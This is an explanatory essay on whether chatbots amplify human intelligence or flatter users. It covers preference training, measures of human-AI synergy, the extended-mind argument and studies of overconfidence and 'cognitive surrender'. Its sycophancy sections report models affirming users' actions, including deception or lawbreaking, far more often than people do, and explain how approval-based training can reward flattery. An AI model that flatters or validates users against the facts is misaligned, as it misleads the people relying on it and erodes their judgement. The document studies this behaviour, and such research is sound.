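# Do large language models amplify human intelligence or flatter their users? Sycophancy, confabulation and the burden of proof

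## Background: how chatbots are trained and what the dispute is about

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. A chatbot is an LLM further trained to hold conversations. People use chatbots to draft, translate, summarize documents, study and get advice, and many come away feeling more capable. Researchers disagree about how often that feeling is right. Some hold that chatbots amplify human intelligence, as writing and the computer did. Others hold that chatbots mostly confirm, in fluent prose, what people already thought, and that people then mistake this for their own insight.

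The question matters partly because so many people use chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, in November 2022. It passed one billion active users less than four years later, CTV News reported. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September. The number of actual people is probably somewhat lower, since someone with several accounts or devices may count more than once. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its own research, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

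The dispute is about how large language models affect the people who use them, not whether the models can reason. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) cites the announcement that Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, had verified the proof. OpenAI also offers agents, which are models that carry out continuing tasks on a person's behalf.

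### From predicting text to answering people

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives "Paris" a probability near one. Training shows the model real text with the continuation hidden, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. To do this well over billions of pages, a program has to pick up grammar, many facts and much of the reasoning that people have written down.

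Such a program is not yet an assistant. If asked a question, it may continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the remedy that made chatbots practical, which was to train a model on human preferences so that it produces answers people rate highly. The researchers began with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predicted text, and trained it on demonstrations of good answers. Then they had people, called labelers, judge which of several answers to the same request was better. A second model learned from these comparisons to score answers, and the training pushed the chatbot towards answers with higher scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The resulting models, InstructGPT, had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed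 only in this extra training. Labelers again judged the answers and found them more appropriate than GPT-3's. The new models also followed explicit constraints more reliably.

In the usual version of the method, if answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). The formula has no term for whether A is true. Equal scores mean a predicted even split, and a one-point lead for A means that about 73% of people are expected to choose it.

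Training for approval usually does no harm, because people like true answers. Suppose a shopkeeper writes that she cut a price by 20%, then raised it by 20%, and so is back at the original price. In one answer, the model congratulates her on keeping her prices steady. In another, it points out that £100 became £80 and then £96. A labeler who does the sum prefers the correction. If 73% of labelers choose it, the correction ends up scoring one point higher, so training for approval also trains the model to give the true answer. But a labeler who is in a hurry, or who shares the mistake, may well prefer the friendly answer. If only 27% choose the correction, it ends up scoring one point lower, and the same procedure favours the error. Arithmetic is a mild case because anyone can check it, whereas a business plan or a reading of a blood test is much harder for a labeler to judge. The later discussion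 of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user where the facts do not warrant it) examines how far training exploits this difficulty.

### The case for amplification

The hope that computers would make people more intelligent is much older than the chatbot. Its founding document is *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report to the United States Air Force by Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute. Engelbart's aim was to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as he needs to, and solve it. By increased capability he meant faster or better comprehension, faster or better solutions, some useful grasp of a situation that had been too complex before, and solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble. He had in mind a whole way of working that combined hunches and trial and error with powerful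 concepts and electronic aids, rather than "isolated clever tricks".

Engelbart's example was an architect working at a screen with a computer, which Engelbart called a "clerk". The architect sets a building into a hillside, enters the floor thickness and wall height, looks at the result and changes it. He wants to be sure that glare from the windows won't blind a driver on the road above, and the clerk calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect has the ideas and asks the questions, while the clerk calculates, stores information and draws. Unlike the clerk, a modern chatbot will also propose designs and compliment the architect on his own.

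Engelbart did not think the machine would achieve much alone. He listed four means by which a culture extends people's native abilities: artifacts, language, methodology (procedures for organizing problem solving) and training. He wanted to improve the trained person together with the other three. He thought native intelligence was probably not what limited people's effectiveness, and he expected the quickest gains from giving a person a computer with a display and developing new methods of thinking to go with it. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration between people and AI, connects this framework to Engelbart's 1968 public demonstration of the computer mouse, hypertext and real-time text editing. The idea then became part of how the industry presents itself. The Third Hemisphere's *Silicon Valley’s Mythology of Human Amplification*, which treats the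 promise as folklore, opens with Steve Jobs in 1981, explaining in front of an Apple II what a personal computer was for.

*Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) draws on the history of writing to argue that AI can extend human thought. Writing let people store knowledge outside their heads, where it could accumulate, and that made large-scale trade, law and engineering possible. Literacy took over some of the work of memory, yet it enlarged the intellect by opening up new kinds of thought. The paper places AI after writing and the printing press in a line of tools that let people think further by handing over part of their mental work. The comparison is a good reply to the assumption that handing work over must weaken the mind. It is weaker evidence about chatbots in particular because a chatbot, unlike a book, fits its answer to the question, including any hints about the answer the user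 hopes for.

A more guarded version comes from Sarkar (2025), a researcher at Microsoft, who imagines AI that helps people understand a job better as well as get it done. He expects quality to improve as a result, because better thinking starts from better questions. His claim is about what chatbots could do if designers set out to support thought, and it leaves open what ordinary products do now. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), which grew out of a workshop on tools for thought, describes systems that challenge the user with provocations or questions. Others help her reason forward towards a solution, as Engelbart's architect does, so that she understands each stage and can check it. The paper links a greater risk of over-reliance to systems that deliver a finished answer and leave the user to reason backward from it.

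### The case against

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) give one of the fullest statements of the sceptical position in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They start from a change in how people get information. A search engine returns a list of documents, and the reader has to compare them and decide which to believe. A chatbot returns one answer in confident prose that smooths over the disagreements among its sources, so the reader gets a conclusion without having weighed the evidence. They call this condition "Epistemia" and describe it as "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

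They support this by describing an LLM as taking a random walk through a network of tokens, moving at each step to a continuation that the previous text makes probable. On this account, no point in the network corresponds to truth, so the model produces true and false sentences in the same way. They argue that larger models estimate the probabilities more precisely and become more convincing, but gain no knowledge.

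This account of the models is the weaker half of the argument. Any program that writes by choosing one token after another fits the description of a random walk, however it computes the probabilities, so the description cannot show that the program does no reasoning. The mathematics of 2026 also counts heavily against the idea that scale improves only the surface, because Lean rejects an invalid step however plausible it sounds. The point about readers does not depend on any of this, since copying out a correct answer takes no more judgement than copying out a wrong one. Better models might even make matters worse, because people who seldom catch a mistake have less reason to look for one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues partly anticipate this when they write that the danger lies in the systems' success at "making evaluation optional".

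Sceptics worry that chatbots not only write plausibly but also agree with users too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. A person may bring a half-formed opinion to such a chatbot, receive it back well argued, and count the argument as her own thinking. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) also criticises the conversational format, arguing that it gives users an illusion of high agency while they lose skills through over-reliance.

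The two camps disagree about what usually happens when ordinary people use ordinary chatbots, though they are closer than their slogans suggest. Sarkar would not deny that some chatbots flatter, and a sceptic can grant that an expert who checks every line gains a lot from using one.

### Why satisfied users do not settle it

What users report is by far the easiest evidence to collect. Companies can ask them whether an answer helped, or count how many come back. But both positions predict satisfied users. People will be pleased if their understanding has grown, and also if a long, well-written answer has just told them they were right.

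How far evidence should shift the odds between two hypotheses depends on the ratio of its probabilities under each. Suppose 90% of users would call their chatbot helpful if it extended their abilities, and 90% would also do so if it mainly flattered them. The ratio is then one, and favourable reports leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. In some settings the ratio may be below one, which would make favourable reports evidence of flattery. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues preferred flattering models to plainer ones even when the flattering models gave them bad advice, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

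Growth in use has the same defect. When OpenAI announced its billionth user, it said that people use the technology more deeply as they "gain confidence" in it, according to CTV News, but the dispute is about whether that confidence is justified. Preference training also aims at approval, and researchers quoted by TIME describe "perverse incentives" to train models towards flattery. If the training worked, we would expect users to be satisfied whether or not the answers were good.

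### What a trial can show

Better evidence has to come from comparing what people do with and without a chatbot. Employees who use one may write better reports than those who don't simply because they were already better writers, or were keener or less busy. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning the chatbot by chance. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in talent, keenness and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. The group without the chatbot, called the control group, shows what would have happened anyway.

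The choice of control group matters a great deal. A chatbot might look impressive compared with no help at all and still be no better than a search engine. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, and preregistered them, meaning they recorded their plan beforehand so that they could not pick a favorable analysis later. The experiments compared sycophantic models with less agreeable ones, so they can isolate the effect of flattery but cannot show whether people are better off with a chatbot than without one.

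Even in a fair comparison, chance may put a few more strong people in one group. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of values around the measured effect. If they repeated the trial many times and computed the usual 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. If 60 of 100 people with a chatbot solve a problem, and 50 of 100 people without one do, the measured benefit is 10 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +24. The trial is therefore compatible with a large benefit and also with slight harm. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval shrinks to between about 6 and 14 points, and it becomes hard to believe that the chatbot has no benefit. A larger trial reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. If the researchers asked people how much they felt they had learned,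 a larger trial would measure that feeling more precisely, but it still wouldn't measure how much they had learned.

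## What it would mean for a chatbot to amplify intelligence

"Amplify" can mean several things, and a chatbot may do one without doing another. Four of these claims are precise enough to measure. Let *H* be the average score of people working alone on a task, *A* the score of the model alone, and *T* the score of people and model together. Let *L* be the score that people who had the model get later without it, and *B* the score that people using the model believe they got.

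Augmentation means that people score higher with the model (*T*) than without it (*H*). Synergy means that they also score higher than the model does alone (*A*). To measure retained skill, researchers test people later without the model and compare their score (*L*) with that of similar people who never had it (*C*). Miscalibration is the score people believe they earned with the model (*B*) minus their actual score (*T*), so it is positive when they overrate their work.

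Suppose, with invented numbers, that trainee accountants answer 100 tax questions. Alone they get 50 right, and the model alone gets 80. Trainees with the model get 70 but believe they got 85. A month later, without the model, they get 45, while trainees who never had it still get 50.

| Claim | Test | Invented example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | *T* > *H* | 70 against 50 | Passes |
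| Synergy | *T* > max(*H*, *A*) | 70 against 80 | Fails |
| Retained skill | *L* at least equal to *C* | 45 against 50 | Fails |
| Accurate self-assessment | *B* − *T* near zero | 85 − 70 = 15 | Fails |

An advertiser could truthfully say that the chatbot raised the trainees' scores by 40%. But the trainees would have scored higher by copying every answer it gave. They have also lost some skill, and they think the chatbot raised their scores by 35 points when it raised them by 20.

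Synergy always implies augmentation, but augmentation implies synergy only where people alone are at least as good as the model. The miscalibration formula has a weakness, since large errors in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero. If half the trainees overrated themselves by 20 points and the other half underrated themselves by 20, *B* − *T* would be zero.

### What experiments have found

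Evidence on the first two tests comes mainly from meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers, so the results are background to the question about chatbots. To compare tasks scored in different ways, the paper uses Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

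People with AI beat people alone by *g* = 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The typical result thus resembled that of the trainee accountants on both tests.

The results depended on the type of task, and even more on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When the task was to choose among fixed options, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19), but it rested on only 34 effects and its confidence interval included zero. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI to begin with (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone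 when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One study tested two tasks with the same interface and drew participants from the same pool. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

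Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, put this idea in mathematical form and show that synergy depends on people and AI each catching the other's errors. For answers that are simply right or wrong, *T* − *A* equals the share of cases in which the model was wrong and the final answer right, minus the share in which the model was right and the final answer wrong. The difference was −4 points for the hotel reviews, where people spoiled more of the AI's answers than they corrected, and +17 for the birds. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI can discourage people from correcting its errors, the only way they could improve on its answers.

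A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and so applies directly to chatbots. It used AI agents to search for experiments, decide which qualified and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. The pattern was the same as before, with *g* = 0.53 for augmentation and −0.35 for synergy. The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. The synergy figure comes from only 171 effects, since few researchers also tested the model alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Results vary so much between experiments that neither average is a good predictor for a particular use.

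People improved most over working alone when the AI was better at the task than they were, and these were mostly decision tasks. Results on the first two tests were also better when people and AI handled different parts of the job, but this is only a correlation, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. The analysis does not address the third test, because the pooled results do not establish what happens to learning or skill afterwards.

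These averages may understate what practised users can achieve. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical experiment was a single session with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only 10 papers included such feedback. Synergy tended to be positive where people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers (*g* = 0.30, though the interval included zero). With explanations alone, it was clearly negative (*g* = −0.31). No experiment varied the feedback, so something else about those papers could account for the difference. Still, people presumably need to find out when a model was wrong to learn when to overrule it.

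### Skill at working with AI

An average also doesn't show how people differ. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) analysed data from 667 people who had solved reasoning problems with and without a chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. This is augmentation in the sense used here, rather than the synergy in the paper's title, because the comparison is with people working alone.

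More unusually, Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at solving problems with AI was statistically distinct from skill at solving them alone. People who were better at inferring what others know did better with the chatbot, but no better without it. People who were weaker on their own gained the most, though the strongest still scored highest. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that users in this study improved even on problems that neither they nor the model could solve alone. That is better evidence of synergy than the average gain, although a model that fails a problem once may solve it when someone asks again.

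Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a small pilot in which people estimated the probability of real events, such as economic and political developments. The error score runs from 0 (best) to 100, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 25. People alone averaged 14.7, and the models alone averaged 5.5. Ming sorted the 42 people who worked with a model by how they had used it. The 24 who mostly adopted its answers scored 10.4. Nine who used it to check a guess they had already made scored 31.7, worse than people without AI or a forecaster who always answers 50%. Another nine reasoned back and forth with the model, exploring what might make a forecast wrong while the model handled the parts that depended on data. They scored 3.8, better than any of the four models alone.

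The 42 averaged about 13.6, slightly better than people alone but far worse than the models. The averages don't show that nine people seem to have achieved synergy and that the model may have made nine others worse. But nine is a very small number, and Ming didn't assign people to different ways of working. The successful forecasters were also more curious and intellectually humble, and scored higher on reasoning tests, so they might have done well with any method.

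### Calculators, spectacles and colleagues

If a colleague does all of a person's work and scores 95 where the person would have scored 50, augmentation is 45 points but synergy is zero, because *T* equals *A*. Augmentation alone therefore doesn't show whether the person was helped or replaced. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it can still be the right measure where law, ethics or safety requires a human to do the job. In most other cases, an employer who cares only about the result would do better to let the colleague work alone.

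A ghostwriter is a less clear case. A retired general records his memories, and the ghostwriter turns them into a good book that neither could have produced alone. This is synergy, but the general writes no better than before. If he concludes from the reviews that he writes well, he also fails the test of accurate self-assessment. Someone who has a chatbot turn her notes into an essay is in much the same position.

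Glasses pass the first two tests. A short-sighted person reads a distant sign better with them, and glasses can't read anything on their own. When she takes them off, she sees about as well as if she had never worn them. Glasses don't amplify her intelligence, because they only improve what reaches her eyes and she still does all the reasoning. The four tests measure performance on whatever task the researcher chooses, so they bear on intelligence only if the task requires it.

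A calculator takes over mental work, but it cannot decide which calculation a problem requires, so a person who solves more problems with one achieves synergy almost automatically. She may well become slower at long division than people who never had a calculator, and so fail the third test, but most people consider that trade-off worthwhile.

Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which here means handing part of a mental task to a tool while keeping control of the reasoning. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) gives simple examples such as counting on the fingers, tilting the head to read rotated text and writing a note. People also offload onto one another, for instance by asking a friend to remind them of something, as *Can you help me?* (Armitage and Redshaw, 2024) notes. According to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*,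 external reminders can cut memory errors in experiments to a tenth or less. But offloading can also weaken memory, as Socrates feared writing would. The full title of *Consequences of cognitive offloading* describes offloading as "boosting performance but diminishing memory".

Whether a chatbot user is offloading depends on what she hands over. Someone who plans a study and has the chatbot format the references has kept the reasoning, while someone who also asks for the plan is closer to the person with the brilliant colleague. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) expect that generative AI will often replace students' thinking rather than extend it.

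### Is the tool part of the thinker?

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) implies that the third test is misconceived. It begins with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling blocks into gaps. Rotating a block in the mind takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while finding and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 300, and players often press the button to find out whether the block fits. Clark and Chalmers argue that since everyone would call this operation thinking if it took place inside the head, it is part of the player's thinking wherever it takes place.

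They then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers hold that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up.

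Applied to chatbots, the argument makes the loss of unaided skill irrelevant. Clark and Chalmers observe that taking away the external part lowers a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would, and nobody judges a person's intelligence by what would remain after losing part of the brain. On this view, *T* is the thinker's real score, and *L* describes the same thinker without one of its parts. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) takes a similarly relaxed view of the technology, saying that it is human nature to build thinking systems that include non-biological parts.

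However, Otto's notebook counts only because he consults it constantly, can get at it easily, and automatically accepts what he finds there. Clark and Chalmers add that he consciously endorsed each entry in the past, though they are less sure that this is necessary. A chatbot often meets the conditions about access. Access can fail during an outage or an exam, or when the company changes the model, but Clark and Chalmers allow for brief interruptions, since sleep interrupts the brain too. The trust condition is harder to meet. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the argument, Clark says that Google on a mobile phone would not qualify, because people do not automatically accept what they find there. Other people usually don't qualify for the same reason.

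*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) applies this to LLMs. Their accuracy is too uneven for automatic acceptance, so a sensible user checks their answers, and a model used this way is "consulted, not extended". A less careful user may accept everything and so meet the condition as Clark and Chalmers wrote it. But Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto, who long ago wrote down the museum's address as 51st Street by mistake. His notebook is as much a part of his mind as Otto's, but he believes the museum is on 51st Street and walks to the wrong place. A tool therefore makes someone more intelligent only if she trusts it and is right to do so.

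A defender of the extended mind might answer that these conditions apply only to beliefs. The philosopher Gertler separates the claim about beliefs from the claim about processing. On the second claim, a calculator that someone always carries and uses may be part of how she thinks. A chatbot might qualify in the same way even if its user checks every answer, much as a writer thinks by drafting and crossing out. This position is reasonable, but the user still needs unaided skill to check the answers. A bookkeeper who can no longer estimate a total in her head, for example, may not notice that she has typed an extra zero into the calculator, and may send out the wrong invoice.

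## The sense of competence and how far it departs from performance

A person's sense of competence is how well she believes she is doing. Enjoyment and ease may influence it, but someone can enjoy using a chatbot and find the work less tiring while knowing that her answers are poor. Researchers sometimes ask people to estimate their score after a task, which gives the miscalibration *B* − *T*. They may also ask for a confidence rating after each answer, to see whether people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, or ask how much the chatbot helped.

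People find it hardest to say how much a chatbot helped, because they have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. A translator who finishes a contract in three hours with a chatbot knows how long the work took, but she has to guess how long it would have taken on her own.

### Programmers who felt faster

The best-known evidence that such guesses can be badly wrong comes from METR, an organization that evaluates what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed tasks their projects needed and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took two hours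 on average. Developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, both among the leading models of early 2025.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated a cut of 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers a cut of 38%.

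The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. They recorded the actual times themselves, so their own records contained the slowdown. But nobody did the same task with and without AI, so nobody could observe the difference directly. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

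Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from the slowdown. The developers knew their large, mature projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute, and the results are compatible with big speedups on small new projects. The trial is stronger evidence that experienced people can misjudge whether AI helps them than that AI slows programmers down.

The slowdown has probably not lasted. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR writes these estimates as −18% and −4%, where the minus sign means less time, which is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the original group's estimate as "essentially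 unchanged", although it had moved from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup.

Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. If the people and tasks with the most to gain stayed out of the experiment, the true speedup is larger than the estimates. This reasoning relies on developers' own sense of where AI helps, which the first trial gave some reason to doubt. But developers are much less likely to be mistaken about a difference between 2 hours and 20 than about a difference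 of 20%.

Self-reported gains are much larger than anything the experiments have measured. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found a median reported speedup of three times. The same people said that AI had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed and value can differ because people take on tasks that AI has made quick. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard has saved many hours on something that may matter little to her project.

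Even the figures for value may be too high. METR's own staff, who were familiar with the 2025 trial, reported the lowest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could inspect public work by only two of them and concluded that both were overstating. The sample isn't representative either, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of seven technical staff members' use of Claude Code, a programming agent, in January 2026. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks they used it for, and METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the real gain. Programmers in 2026 are therefore probably right that AI makes them faster, but nobody has a reliable figure to check their estimates against.

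### Less effort can feel like less time

Short everyday tasks are easier to time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 24 of them, each taking less than five minutes, such as naming ten Olympic medalists, explaining how to boil an egg or summarizing an article. Of the 1,237 participants, 401 predicted how long the tasks would take and 836 did them, either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

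Participants' predictions of their unaided times were off by less than three seconds on average. With AI, the tasks took about 58 seconds longer than they had predicted. They expected AI to save more than a minute per task, but overall it saved no time. Yu and colleagues call this mistake a "speedup illusion". Participants expected help from a highly intelligent person to save only about 17 seconds.

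AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks but no time on the easy ones. The model needed only about three seconds to respond, and people spent the rest of the time writing prompts and dealing with the answers. On one logic problem, participants expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but it added nearly two because GPT-4o gave long answers that were hard to follow.

Yet the work felt easier, with reported effort falling by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time. This could also explain part of what happened to the programmers, some of whom said that working with AI took less effort. The suggestion remains a conjecture, because most of the people who made the predictions had not done the tasks and so could not have been reporting how long the tasks felt. Saving effort is still a benefit. Someone tired at the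 end of the day may sensibly prefer five easy minutes to four hard ones, as long as she knows that she isn't saving time.

### What people think they scored

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use GPT-4o to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult it at least once per question. Afterwards they estimated their own score, the score they would have got without AI, and the score ChatGPT would have got alone. The actual unaided score in the table comes from 3,543 people who took the same test in an earlier study.

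| Score out of 20 | What participants believed | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| People without AI | 11.6 | 9.5 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by about 3.5 points. They believed it had raised them by about 4.9, so they overestimated the benefit much less than they overestimated their score. They also overestimated how well they would have done without it. They thought ChatGPT would have scored higher on its own than they did, and they overestimated its score by about four points. Much of their inflated sense of competence may therefore have been misplaced trust in ChatGPT.

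Participants' confidence in an answer was only slightly informative about whether it was right. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Researchers measure how well confidence distinguishes the two with the AUC, the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the participants' values clustered around 0.6. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21.

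People who do worst on a test usually overestimate themselves most, which psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the effect disappeared when people used ChatGPT. On average, the 110 lowest scorers still overestimated by about 4.5 points and the 22 highest by 1.7, but their statistical model can explain this difference by an upward bias that everyone shared, without assuming that weaker participants were worse at monitoring themselves. Koch's research review, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), uses this result to argue against the popular claim that AI simply amplifies the effect.

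The first study had no control group of its own. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that a second study, with 452 people, included one and offered participants a bonus for estimating their scores correctly. The group with AI again scored higher and again overestimated their scores, so lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation for the error. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question. Many copied in the question and accepted the answer, which gave them little chance to notice a mistake.

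### When the assistant is secretly wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do when a chatbot gives them wrong answers. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total, using seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult the chatbot, but didn't have to. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

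In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not, although they consulted it on only about half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time, compared with 73.2% across all three experiments. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting the model's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which the person keeps control of the reasoning.

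The rate at which people followed wrong answers probably exaggerates how often the chatbot changed anyone's mind. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, so someone who had already settled on 10 cents would count as having surrendered. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% doesn't have this problem, because who had the chatbot and when it was wrong were both random, so it is better evidence that bad advice did harm.

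People with access to the chatbot, which was wrong about half the time, got about 51% of the questions right overall, about 5 points more than people without it. Their confidence was nearly 12 points higher, at 77.0 compared with 65.3 on a scale of 100. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers. People without the chatbot were already much more confident than their accuracy justified, so the chatbot added to an existing overconfidence.

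### Losing the willingness to say "I don't know"

Declining to answer is sometimes the best response. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, and they chose a model that answered almost all of the questions wrongly. The five experiments had 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer.

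In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 44% and 3%. The third experiment also measured confidence. When no money was at stake, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The last experiment showed the AI's answer automatically, as search engines now often do, and people declined only 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI.

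Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Answering therefore made money on average only when the chance of being right was above one half, so someone who felt unsure should often have declined. When Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people of these payments before every question, those without AI declined 41% of the time and those with it only 8%. People with AI became more accurate and asked for its advice less often when money was at stake.

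### Is the extra confidence justified?

A defender of chatbots can object that people ought to feel more confident when they have good help. Suppose a customs clerk would classify 60 of 100 parcels correctly on his own, and a chatbot gets 95 right. If he adopts all its answers, he should be about 95% confident in each, including the five that are wrong. The policy is sensible even though it sometimes leads him to follow a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave accept this point and write that deferring to a statistically better system may be "adaptive or even optimal".

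Planting errors does not fully answer the objection. The participants could not have known that researchers had made the chatbot unreliable, and ordinary experience with chatbots may have given them reason to trust it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their film questions avoid this problem, because relying on a model that is nearly always wrong can't be an efficient division of labour. This shows that the extra confidence was mistaken, but not that it was unreasonable, since a person can reasonably trust a usually reliable source on a topic where it fails.

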